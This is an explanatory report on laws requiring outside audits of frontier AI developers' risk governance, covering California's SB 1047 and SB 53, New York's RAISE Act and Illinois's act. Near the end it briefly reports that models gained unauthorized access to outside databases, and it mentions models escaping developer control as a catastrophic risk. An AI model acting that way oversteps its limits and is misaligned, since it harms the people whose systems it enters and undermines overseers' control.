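# Legal requirements for outside review of how frontier AI developers manage risk

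## What outside review of risk governance means, and what a law requiring it must settle

In an outside review of risk governance, people who do not work for an AI company examine how it identifies and controls the dangers of its most powerful models. They look at the company's rules, roles, decisions and records to find out, for example, who may approve the release of a model, what evidence that person had to see first, and whether the company followed its own procedure. The closest familiar comparison is a financial audit. A financial auditor checks managers' claims against evidence that the public cannot see, but does not run the business or promise that it is sound.

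In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require any AI developer to undergo this kind of outside review, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 had voluntarily committed to commissioning such reviews by May 2025.

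The main reason for outside review is that hardly anyone except the people who carry out a company's safety rules knows whether the company follows them. Customers, governments, rival developers and sometimes even the company's own board cannot tell. Internal safety staff are better informed, but they work under release deadlines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private auditing of AI companies, describes the pressure on such teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

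### Frontier developers and their frameworks

US state laws determine which companies they cover mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Later rounds of training on the same model count toward the total. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold and defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model above it. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois act requires only large frontier developers to have an auditor.

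Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by what models can do, on the grounds that capability bears more directly on risk than computation does. They count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Their proposal would therefore cover a developer that reached the frontier with too little computation to fall under the Illinois act.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime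 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a framework by May 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes most frameworks as working in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Illinois act requires a framework to address ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), incident response, the use of outside assessors, internal governance, and risks from models that the company uses only in-house.

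An invented example will serve for the rest of this section. Suppose a developer's framework contains this commitment:

> Before releasing a model, we test how well it can guide a beginner through laboratory work with dangerous viruses. If it scores above 60 percent, we release it only once a filter stops at least 95 percent of dangerous requests and the chief risk officer has approved the release in writing.

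### Compliance audit, adequacy review, model evaluation

People use the word "audit" for several different activities. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that writers on AI policy often treat auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and assurance as interchangeable. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase alone could describe any of the activities below.

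In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer did what a law or its own framework requires. For the virus commitment, the auditor would ask for the test results, the filter results and the signed approval, and compare their dates with the release date. In an adequacy review, an outsider judges whether the framework is good enough to control the risk, so the reviewer would ask why the threshold is 60 percent and not 40. In a model evaluation, testers examine the model itself by asking it the virus questions or trying to get dangerous requests past the filter.

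Each activity catches faults that the others miss:

| Fault | Compliance audit | Adequacy review | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk officer signed three days after the release | Detects it from the dates | Misses it | Misses it |
| Staff tested an early version, and the released model is more capable | Detects it if the records identify the version | Misses it | Detects the higher score, but not how the mistake happened |
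| Models that score 50 percent already give beginners real help | Misses it | Detects it | Can supply the evidence |
| The filter stops 80 percent of dangerous requests, not 95 | Detects it only if the auditor looks behind the company's reported figure | Misses it | Detects it |
| Employees use an unfiltered version inside the company | Misses it, since the commitment covers only releases | Detects the gap in the commitment | Misses it if testers receive only the released model |

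An adequacy reviewer should also consider whether 95 percent is high enough. If each dangerous request independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, a person who tries 14 times has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore meet its commitment and pass its compliance audit with a filter that fails against people who keep trying.

In practice these kinds of review overlap somewhat. Homewood and colleagues include how a company carries out its framework in an adequacy review, so a thorough reviewer would come across some breaches. The Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessment focuses on model tests and expressly excludes regulatory compliance, but it includes "methodology review", which examines the adequacy of one part of a framework. In such a review, an expert asks whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability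 to make a weapon or only general microbiology.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover all of these areas. They argue that model tests alone are misleading, because risk also depends on hardware, security and how the company makes decisions, and because a model can do harm without being released to the public. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, finds this combination odd and doubts that one organisation should both generate facts (running the virus test) and analyse evidence (reading the score, the filter data and the approval, and drawing a conclusion from them), since the skills seem very different. A law can accommodate both views by making one auditor answerable for the conclusion and letting that auditor hire specialists. The Illinois act leaves room for this, because an auditor's experience may come from employing or contracting with technical experts.

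Illinois requires a compliance audit. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to the ten topics and then follow that description, and the auditor reports whether it substantially did so. The audit provision does not require the auditor to assess whether the 60 percent threshold was sensible.

### Internal controls and levels of assurance

Confirming that one release had the required signature does not show whether the next one will, so an auditor examines internal controls, the procedures and responsible people that make a company follow its own rules. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes internal control as a process that managers use to reach their objectives, including compliance with the law. Managers identify an objective, then design controls and put them in place to achieve it. For the virus commitment, a well-designed control might be software that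 blocks a model's release until the risk officer has entered an approval. The auditor would check that the software works that way, that nobody can disable the requirement unnoticed, and that the officer has enough standing to refuse.

Frameworks are seldom written in a way that makes this easy. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of working from one. The reviewer can use the text as it stands, which takes little work but doesn't clarify vague passages. The reviewer can translate the text into a list of specific controls and mark each one as met or not met. Or the reviewer can translate it into processes and grade how mature each one is on a scale.

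Audits also differ in how sure the auditor must be before giving an opinion. The higher of the two usual levels, reasonable assurance, is a high but not absolute degree of confidence, according to *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), guidance from the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. The auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and can then state positively that the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing came to light to suggest that the company did not comply. *Limited vs reasonable assurance*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, adds that auditors can never test everything at either level.

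An auditor who checks more files is more likely to find releases that went out without approval. Suppose the developer made 40 releases and updates in a year, four of them without approval. An auditor who picks five files at random has a 57 percent chance of seeing none of the four. With twenty files, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The European Commission chose reasonable assurance for audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The audit provision in the Illinois act doesn't specify a level of assurance and refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI, with four levels that depend largely on how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. They regard the first level as the best of current practice. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by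 the company, but they think the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today might therefore reach reasonable assurance on a narrow matter, such as whether approvals came before releases, but be unable to rule out deliberate deception about the company's overall safety.

### The choices in every mandate

A company that commissions a review voluntarily can settle the terms by contract, but a legislature that requires one must either set the terms in advance or leave them to a regulator or the company.

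- Which companies does the law cover? Computation and revenue are fairly easy to verify, while capability is closer to the danger. Narrow coverage has a cost of its own: Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers undergo audits, the responsible ones bear the expense and the public stays exposed to the rest.
- Who picks the auditor, and who pays? The candidates that Homewood and colleagues consider range from the Big Four accounting firms to law firms, security auditors and specialist model testers such as METR and Apollo Research, alone or in combination. If the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Illinois allows the developer to pay but forbids it to tie the fee to the result. For Bogen, independence also depends on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public.
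- What does the auditor examine, and how often? The law can ask for compliance, adequacy, model tests or a mixture. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion about a fast-changing system can mislead within days or weeks. They would keep periodic audits for slow-moving things such as governance and add reviews after major releases or serious incidents.
- What may the auditor see? Organisation charts are harmless enough. Internal reports, staff interviews and code tell an auditor far more, and they do more damage if they leak. Homewood and colleagues recount that an Amazon Web Services insider spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's stored data. A law can respond by limiting access or by controlling it, for example by making auditors read sensitive papers on the company's premises.
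- Who reads the report? The full text may go to the board, to a regulator or to the public, and a redacted report, with confidential passages removed, may go to everyone else. Redaction has a price in trust. Buck describes the extreme case as a report whose message is that, on the basis of private facts, things look fine. Outsiders then have only the auditor's reputation to go on.
- What does a bad finding cost? It might cost nothing beyond embarrassment. It might lead to a fine, to closer attention from a regulator, or to a delay. Homewood and colleagues consider holding back certain development or deployment steps until the company complies in key areas, or, more strictly, in all of them.

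The answers affect one another. Giving an auditor full access does little for the public if nobody outside the company reads the report, and a severe penalty gives a developer that can choose its own auditor a strong motive to look for a lenient one.

### Timeline

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 followed in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

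- October 2022: The EU adopts the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines; the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) supplies the detailed audit rules a year later.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, which included a yearly compliance audit.
- July 2025: The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears, with provisions on external model evaluation.
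- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law without an audit duty.
- December 2025: New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, the second state law on frontier developers.
- July 2026: Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with yearly compliance audits from 2028.
- 2026: California adds SB 813 and AB 1405, on approving and registering those who assess AI.
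- September 2026: Federal bills feature in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), while Congress remains at an impasse, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports.
- December 2026: The White House publishes deadlines for its voluntary September accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee's compliance review by January 31, 2027, but no date binds the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out.

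## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its yearly compliance audit

Almost two years before Illinois enacted its audit law, the California Legislature passed a similar requirement in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate accepted the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill gave the auditor a wider job than the Illinois act does, but a developer that skipped its audit would probably have paid no fine unless somebody came to harm.

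### Which developers needed an auditor

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the developer reasonably estimated that the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if that work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

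SB 1047's audit requirement did not depend on a developer's revenue. A start-up with no sales that spent $150 million on one large training run would have needed an auditor in California, whereas the Illinois act exempts it until its revenue passes $500 million. The law firm Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) describes the cost threshold as a way to leave out small companies' models. The threshold excludes them only as long as small companies cannot raise the money for such a run.

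From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts, which changed only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) warned that if computing became so cheap that a dangerous model cost less than $100 million to train, only the legislature could bring that model back under the law. The committee also estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, so the audit duty was meant for models that nobody had yet built.

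### What the auditor had to examine

The audit clause is subdivision (e) of section 22603. It required an independent audit of compliance "with the requirements of this section", so the auditor's job depended on what else the section contained. It contained a good deal:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol (the bill's name for what later laws call a frontier AI framework). It also had to put senior staff in charge of making employees and contractors follow the protocol.
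- Before release, and before any in-house use beyond training and testing, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
- It could not use or release the model in those ways if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
- It had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

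Critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Some of these duties suit a compliance audit in the narrow sense. For example, an auditor can check whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. The bill would also have made the protocol easier to audit by requiring developers to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether staff had followed them. Homewood and colleagues describe reviewers who must translate vague frameworks into lists of controls, which SB 1047 would have required the developer to do when writing the protocol.

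Other duties are hard to check without an adequacy review. SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to specify protections that, if they worked, would fulfil the developer's duty of reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk. In the earlier example, the protocol allows release once a filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests. To report on whether that protocol met the requirement, an auditor would have had to assess whether 95 percent was enough. The Illinois audit does not cover that question.

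It is uncertain how far auditors would have gone in assessing reasonable care. Courts apply that standard in negligence cases, usually after an injury, and an auditor might well have preferred to record only that the developer had a process. The bill's factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care included whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. An auditor could have used the same test, but would normally have had only the redacted versions of other companies' protocols for comparison.

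The audit report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance, with any recommendations for improving the company's policies and processes;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company had named senior people to ensure compliance and given them real power;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

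The third item would have required the auditor to judge whether those senior people had real authority, not just check paperwork. But the clause did not require an overall verdict or specify whether assurance should be reasonable or limited, so two auditors could have done very different amounts of work and produced reports that looked alike.

The bill required the developer to give the auditor access to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. It did not specify who decided what was necessary, and the access clause did not mention staff interviews, visits or direct use of the model. The auditor had to follow best practices for auditors and the state's audit regulations, and could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report. The developer chose the auditor, and the bill left questions of independence to the regulations. It had no counterpart to the Illinois ban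 on tying the auditor's fee to the result.

### Who would have read the report

The bill would have required the developer to prominently publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send one to the Attorney General, who could have obtained the full version on request. The developer could have redacted information only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The bill exempted the report from the California Public Records Act, so the public could not have used a records request to get it from the Attorney General. The developer would have had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years.

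A developer that redacts a report about itself may be tempted to hide unfavorable findings. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that he expected the audits to help prevent improper redactions. This makes sense for the safety protocol, since the auditor could compare the full text with the published version. Redactions to the audit report itself could have been checked by the next year's auditor, because the limits on redaction were in the same section as the developer's other duties. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have had to suspect a problem and ask about it.

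The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer would have had to describe how they had verified compliance and assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. If the statement expressed confidence but the auditor reported weak controls, the Attorney General would have had good reason to request the auditor's unredacted report.

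### State audit rules and penalties

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit requirements by January 1, 2027, and new regulations every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. The rules would have had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. One seat was for a member of the AI industry, but no board member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

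Audits would have begun in January 2026, up to a year before the rules were due, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow.

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the possible fines differed a great deal:

| Who broke the rules | Highest civil penalty | Did it require harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, including one that skipped its audit or withheld the report | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model; 30 percent for later violations | Yes |
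| A developer that silenced or punished a whistleblower in breach of the Labor Code | An amount fixed by the Labor Code | No |
| An auditor who broke the audit clause or the state's audit rules deliberately or recklessly | $50,000; $100,000 for later violations; $10 million in total for related ones | No |
| A computing-cluster operator that failed to check its customers | The same as for auditors | No |

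For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the developer could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The fines applied only if the violation itself caused bodily injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk to public safety, though the harm did not have to be severe enough to count as a "critical harm." Failing to get an audit would rarely meet that condition. If a model did cause damage, the Attorney General would have found it easier to attribute the damage to a failed safeguard than to a missing audit.

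The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, such as an order to hire an auditor. The final text did not make injunctions conditional on harm, but Calvin points out that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar.

A bad audit report would have had no automatic consequences, such as blocking a release or obliging the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. It could still have hurt the company in court, because how faithfully the developer had followed its protocol would have been one factor in judging reasonable care.

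Under SB 1047, an auditor who lied in a report could be fined even if no one was harmed, while a developer that never hired an auditor could be fined only if harm occurred. The undated *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same reading of which fines depended on harm, and puts the auditor's fine at $50,000 per violation. The clause on auditors required intent or recklessness, so an honest but careless auditor faced no fine under it.

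The passage on auditors' fines also seems to contain drafting mistakes. It allows fines without proof of intent for breaches of paragraph (6) of the audit clause, but that paragraph sets out the developer's duty to publish. The ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). An auditor who knowingly lied would still have been liable, because the passage also covers deliberate breaches of the other paragraphs. Read literally, the $50,000 ceiling applies to violations of the section on computing clusters, so an auditor could have disputed whether it applied to audits. The audit clause also refers auditors to regulations under the wrong subdivision, which covers computing thresholds.

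### How the audit clause changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February 7 and September 3, 2024. For outside review, four of the stages matter:

| Stage | Outside check | First audits | Who received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Optional | None required | The developer sent its own certification to a new Frontier Model Division |
| June 20 | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor before use or release | 2028 | The Division |
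| July 3 | Yearly audit, without accreditation | 2028 | The Division |
| Final text | Yearly audit under binding state rules | 2026 | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request |

Early drafts of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* relied on developers to assess their own models. One draft required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed the bill that spring and called this requirement a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet (CalChamber, 2024). As of June, developers could still avoid most of the bill's other duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capability.

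The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the timing confusing, and it saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill that treated such models as inherently risky. On June 18 it proposed amendments that would remove the exemption and require outside audits. CalChamber's complaint about self-certification thus helped to end it, though CalChamber had not asked for audits.

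The June version of the bill gave auditors the most power. From 2028, it would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. For developers, the certificate would have worked much like a licence issued by private auditors, although the committee insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing regime. The 2028 start would presumably have given the Division time to accredit auditors.

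That version lasted about two weeks. In the July 3 draft, the California Legislature replaced the certificate and the accreditation scheme with a yearly audit, and reduced the Division's role in auditing to issuing guidance on how to do it well. Neither an auditor nor a shortage of accredited auditors could delay a release any longer.

The July draft also required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and, once audits began, to attach the latest audit report. An officer would have been uncomfortable certifying compliance if that report listed violations. Violations could be fined even if they caused no harm, at up to 10 percent of the computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A company that skipped its audit from 2028 onward could therefore have been fined millions of dollars.

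Wiener's amendments of August 15 removed most of this pressure. They dropped the penalty of perjury and made developers' fines depend on harm or an imminent threat. Calvin says the second change answered worries about premature enforcement. In July, the harm condition had applied to injunctions, including orders to shut a model down, but not to fines, and the amendments in effect reversed this.

The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* calls this the biggest change of the round. Calvin attributes it to concern about too much institutional overhead, and Pluribus News noted that it would likely make the bill cheaper when California was short of money. Without the Division, the bill had no specialist office to receive audit reports, so it relied on publication and the Attorney General instead.

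The amendments relaxed enforcement against developers but tightened it against auditors. They turned the state's guidance on audits into binding regulation and added the fines for misrepresentation.

Another August change affected what an auditor would measure. Until then, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The phrase described how safe the protocol had to make the model, not an auditor's level of confidence. The final bill required reasonable care instead, so an auditor would have judged the developer's conduct more than the result. Calvin explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that a developer cannot foresee every harm.

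The August amendments also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. Calvin's list of the amendments does not include this change, and the reason for the change is unclear. The accreditation scheme, which might have justified a later date, had already been removed in July. With the earlier date, the first audits would have come before the state's audit rules.

### Reactions to the audit clause, and the veto

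The bill's critics concentrated on provisions other than the audit. CalChamber argued that the federal government should handle the subject, and the Assembly committee quoted its objections to the exemption and to the requirement that developers be able to shut models down. CalChamber feared that developers could not release open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

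According to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*, many critics doubted that the Frontier Model Division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. That doubt also applied to the accreditation of auditors, because the June draft relied on the Division to decide who was competent to audit. Abolishing the Division did not resolve the problem, because the Government Operations Agency then had to write the audit rules. The larger Board of Frontier Models, which had seats for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, partly addressed it.

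Among developers, Anthropic had the most visible influence on the August text. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Senator Wiener as believing that the amendments met the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry. He did not mention audits in that quote. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him conceding that the changes did not include everything stakeholders had requested.

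The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill as a whole. The closest thing to an argument for the audit clause came from current and former employees of AI companies, in a June 2024 open letter with which the Assembly committee opened its analysis. They wrote that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that corporate governance structures the companies designed themselves would not be enough to change this. The committee argued that the bill's burden was light because its risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to carry out. If so, an audit would mainly have checked whether developers were carrying out those procedures.

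Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His concerns were about which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024). This objection applied to the audit clause only to the extent that the bill's thresholds determined who needed an auditor. The legislature could have addressed it by redefining "covered model" and leaving the audit clause, subdivision (e), unchanged. Instead, the successor bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without requiring developers to hire an auditor.

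## SB 53, the RAISE Act and other state bills: audit duties removed, delayed or pending

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules grounded in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The expert group he convened supported third-party assessment in its June 2025 report. Even so, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law without the audit duties that earlier versions had contained.

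### What the California experts recommended

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The report argues that transparency is inherently limited because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It therefore calls third-party risk assessment "essential".

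The group argued that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. It said these outsiders also come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice risks that a company's staff overlook, and that they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It expected published, verified results to make companies compete on safety. It also cited energy companies whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm, and argued that outside assessment could have helped policymakers act on such evidence.

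Much of this supports model evaluation better than compliance audits, because thousands of people can probe a chatbot but no developer will let that many read its release approvals. A hired auditor also fits the group's idea of independence badly. The group contrasted third parties with "second-party contractors", and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays looks a lot like a contractor. The energy example is the best argument for auditing a company's risk governance, because the evidence in that case was in company files.

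MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* nonetheless describes the report as recommending third-party audits, and the Assembly committee interpreted it the same way.

### How SB 53 gained an audit duty and lost it

The version of SB 53 that Senator Wiener brought to the committee in July 2025 had no audit duty. The committee considered this a gap, and Wiener agreed to require yearly audits from January 2030. People who commented on the experts' draft report had warned that evaluators lacked common standards and struggled to get access to models, and they doubted there were enough qualified auditors. The committee responded by giving the auditing market four years to grow. It argued that governments should foster useful markets that do not develop on their own, and that accountability should not wait for a catastrophe.

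The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol in the past year, and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. For example, if a developer promised "a strong filter" instead of one that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, the auditor would have had to report that the promise was too unclear to check. The auditor would not have had to judge whether 95 percent was enough, although the committee's analysis had mentioned evaluating whether developers used appropriate methods to reduce risk. The audit team would have had to include, as employees or contractors, at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models.

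Very few people would have seen the audit results. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing. The audit clause gave the Attorney General no right to the full report. The summaries would have been exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General could have used them in the yearly public report only in anonymous, aggregated form. Californians might have learned that a developer had broken its protocol, but not which developer. SB 1047 would have given them a redacted copy of each report.

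A developer that knowingly skipped its audit faced a fine of at most $100,000, unless the omission created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The amended bill covered only companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, so the fine was less than 0.1% of a company's yearly revenue, and perhaps less than the price of an audit. An auditor who broke the rules faced a fine of up to $10,000.

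Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no audit duty, so legislators must have removed it in the eleven weeks after the committee hearing. Their reason is unclear. The shortage of auditors does not explain the removal very well, because the 2030 start date was meant to deal with it. Industry pressure is a plausible reason. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and CalChamber and other trade groups opposed it unless amended. But they took those positions before the committee added audits, so the audit clause can't have been their original objection.

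### What SB 53 requires instead

A large frontier developer must have a framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

Neither provision requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. A company whose framework makes no firm promise about outside evaluators could presumably comply by reporting that none took part. But if the framework promises an outside evaluation before each release, skipping one violates SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

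The July version would have required developers to disclose more about evaluators, including how much access evaluators had before release, how long they had it, and whether they were independent. Developers would also have had to disclose any restrictions they had placed on the evaluators' work or on what evaluators could tell the public or officials. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether evaluators had a month of unrestricted testing or an afternoon with a finished product.

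The final law is stricter in another respect. The July text required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a protocol, and the enacted text adds the words "comply with". The law therefore adds the duty that a compliance auditor would check, but it no longer requires an auditor.

Enforcement depends heavily on what developers and their employees report. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use in-house. A large developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance, but the law excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. A manager who sincerely believes that the risk officer approved every release might therefore say so without penalty, even if the files, which an auditor would have checked, show otherwise.

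*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. This description somewhat overstates the government's power to verify. SB 53's sections on frameworks and incident reporting entitle the state to documents that developers write about themselves, but do not authorize it to inspect a company.

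The Carnegie report does not treat this as sufficient. It argues that California must build on SB 53 and strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem." It notes that in the year after the law passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It also raises the question of how detailed frameworks should be, which would matter a great deal to any future auditor. Singer and Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 expert report, so the Carnegie report is more a continuation of that project than a second opinion on it. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

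### Did New York's RAISE Act require an audit?

Sources conflict on whether the RAISE Act required third-party audits when New York legislators passed it in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists audits among the bill's duties, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them arguably the most significant difference between the bill and SB 53. According to MultiState, an amendment had already removed the audit requirement.

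The successive versions largely explain the disagreement:

| Version | Yearly outside audit? | Who would have received the report | Highest fine for skipping the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, March 2025 | Yes | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request | 5 percent of the cost of computing used to train the developer's frontier models; 15 percent for later violations |
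| Print A | Yes | The public and the state's homeland security division, with redactions; that division or the Attorney General almost in full on request | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
| As passed, June 2025 | No | – | – |
| As amended, March 2026 | No | – | – |

The California committee's footnote links to print A, so the committee was probably describing a superseded text. The sponsor's memo may have misled others, because its list of requirements included the third-party review that the amendment removed. The passed bill kept a yearly review of the safety protocol, but the developer conducts that review itself, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains.

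The RAISE Act as introduced (New York State Senate, *A. 6453*) included an audit clause that was later removed. The clause was nearly identical to SB 1047's and would have made questions of adequacy just as hard to avoid.

New York's version had more force than California's because its fines did not depend on anyone getting hurt. A developer that had spent $400 million on computing for its frontier models could have been fined up to $20 million for skipping one audit. That fine depended on a spending figure the developer reported. The New York State Senate's print A instead set flat maximum fines, which did not depend on a self-reported figure. Under both prints, the audit duty would have started when the law took effect, ninety days after enactment, or ninety days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. Neither print set out a way to accredit auditors or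 barred fees that depended on the audit's result.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that this version closely tracks SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

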